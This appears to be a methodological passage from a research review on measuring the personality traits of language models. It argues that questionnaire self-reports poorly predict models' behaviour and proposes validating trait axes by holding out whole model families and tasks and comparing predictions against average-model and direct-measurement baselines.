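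The researchers compared models' self-ratings with their advice only in scenarios where people disagreed about what to do, to avoid cases with an obviously right answer. All 25 models rated themselves below the middle of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This gap is weak evidence that the self-ratings are inaccurate, because a 3 out of 7 on a questionnaire doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of scenarios. Stronger evidence is that self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice. The scenarios closely matched the questionnaire statements, so it is harder to blame this failure on the choice of traits.

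### Self-report, the traits or the coordinates

The gap between trait scores and behaviour has three possible explanations. Models may describe themselves inaccurately, the chosen traits may be the wrong ones, or models may not have general positions because their behaviour depends too much on the situation.

The evidence is strongest against self-report, which fails with human traits, with assistant habits and with statements matched closely to the behaviour. The Big Five also do badly, but most studies measured them by questionnaire, so it is hard to tell whether the traits or the method is at fault. The weak link that Zhao and colleagues found between agents' recorded behaviour and their Big Five self-reports does not resolve this, because the comparison changes both the traits and the method.

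Researchers need to leave out self-report to test coordinates fairly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios for *Your LLM, Your Style*, covering 20 patterns of behaviour such as organisation and financial risk. In each scenario, a model chose between two sensible courses of action. Depending on the scenario, the model said what it would do itself, gave everyday or task-related advice, or carried out a task.

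Within one of these settings, profiles from two halves of the scenarios had an average correlation of 0.93. Between settings, the average was 0.76. The correlation was 0.89 between the two kinds of advice but only 0.63 between first-person choices and tasks. The profiles differed from questionnaire scores by an average of 22.7 percentage points.

These figures suggest that behaviour partly carries over between settings, but they may overstate how much of that consistency is specific to each model. Each correlation compares a model's 20 scores in one setting with its 20 scores in another. If almost every model is well organised and avoids ethical risks, even two different models will have similar profiles. Subtracting the average profile in each setting before calculating the correlations would show whether the ways a model differs from the others carry over.

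One experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would measure the same models on the Big Five and on traits derived from recorded behaviour, using both questionnaires and observation for each set of traits. They would then use each set of scores to predict behaviour on new tasks. They would also measure each behaviour directly on some tasks and test whether those measurements predicted the same behaviour on others.

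| What predicts behaviour on new tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Observed scores for both sets of traits, but no questionnaire scores | Self-report is the problem |
| Both kinds of scores for the derived traits, but neither kind for the Big Five | The Big Five are the wrong traits |
| Direct measurements, but no trait scores | Behaviour is stable, but these axes don't summarise it |
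| Nothing | Behaviour varies too much between tasks for a general score |

Mixed results are also possible. If only the observed scores for the derived traits worked, both the questionnaires and the Big Five would be at fault. The third result would count against these particular axes, so researchers would need to try other axes, and more of them, before giving up on coordinates.

### Predicting models and tasks that nobody has used

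A full validation keeps some tasks and some models out of the construction of the axes. For recorded behaviour, it could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the behaviours to predict, and decide in advance how accurate the predictions must be.
2. Divide the tasks into two sets that differ in kind as well as wording. Coding and web browsing could be in the first set, for example, and customer service in the second.
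3. Set aside one whole family of models, such as all the Claude models.
4. Using the other families and the first set of tasks, select the behaviours, calculate their means and standard deviations, and derive the axes. From then on, change nothing.
5. In the same families, estimate how positions on these axes relate to each behaviour in the second set of tasks.
6. Find the positions of the models set aside from their behaviour in the first set of tasks, and use them to predict their behaviour in the second.
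7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for every other family, and average the errors.

Leaving out a single model would make the test too easy. If researchers left out only Claude Opus 4.6, they could predict its behaviour well just because Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaves similarly. That would not show that the axes work for a new developer's models.

Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) followed a similar procedure in *CogBattery*, testing 54 models from 23 families on 13 memory, attention and reasoning tasks. For each family in turn, they used the other families to calculate the first principal component of 12 tasks, then used it to predict the family's scores on the remaining task. Adding the average score on related tasks, such as other tests of working memory, did not reliably improve the predictions more than adding the average score on the same number of randomly chosen tasks.

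Research on personality could apply the same check. If a "caution" score is the average of eight behaviours, it should predict new cautious behaviour better than the average of eight behaviours drawn at random. Good predictions alone would not justify the name, because a prediction made from a weighted sum of all the scores stays the same when the axes are rotated.

Predictions also need to be compared with two baselines. The first predicts the average value for every model, and the second is a direct measurement of the behaviour. Suppose researchers want to know how often four agents ask before deleting a file, and the average in the other families is 50%. The first baseline is then 50% for all four agents, and the second is how often each agent asks when tested.

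| Agent | Actual rate | Prediction from the average model | Prediction from trait scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| D | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| Typical error (points) | | 17.0 | 7.5 |

The trait scores reduce the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) by 56%. This makes them more accurate than directly observing each agent in ten independent runs of the same task, which would give a typical error of about 15 points. Direct observation would be as accurate as the trait scores with about 40 runs, and more accurate with more. A developer who only cares about deleted files can run the 40 tests instead. A trait space becomes worthwhile when one set of scores replaces such tests for many behaviours.

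These baselines are needed even when predictions correlate highly with results. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicted how well each model would perform in a language left out of the calculation. Across 768 combinations of model and language, predictions and results correlated at 0.96. But the typical error was only 39% smaller than with a simple average, because much of the correlation came from differences that the average already captured. The largest errors occurred when a model had unexpected trouble with a particular language. Trait scores could likewise predict which behaviours are common in all models but miss how one model differs from the rest.

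### Results that would count as failure

Trait scores fail as general predictors if, for model families that were left out, they predict behaviour no better than guessing that each model behaves like the average one. If they work for other models from familiar families but not for models from new families, the axes mainly describe the styles of particular developers. If they predict planning in a new coding task but nothing in conversation, they describe the positions of coding agents only and should be reported as such.

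Trait scores can predict a model's behaviour better than assuming it behaves like the average model, and still be impractical if a few direct runs predict each behaviour better at a lower total cost. The scores can also lack discriminant validity. If talkativeness predicts whether an agent asks before deleting a file as well as caution does, the caution axis is not specific to caution.

Small studies can't establish these failures. Contreras estimates that a study needs about 50 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.40, and related models provide less evidence than independent ones. Researchers should estimate the uncertainty in the error reduction by resampling whole model families. If the resulting interval includes both zero and a useful improvement, the test is inconclusive. If it excludes every useful improvement, the trait scores have failed the test.
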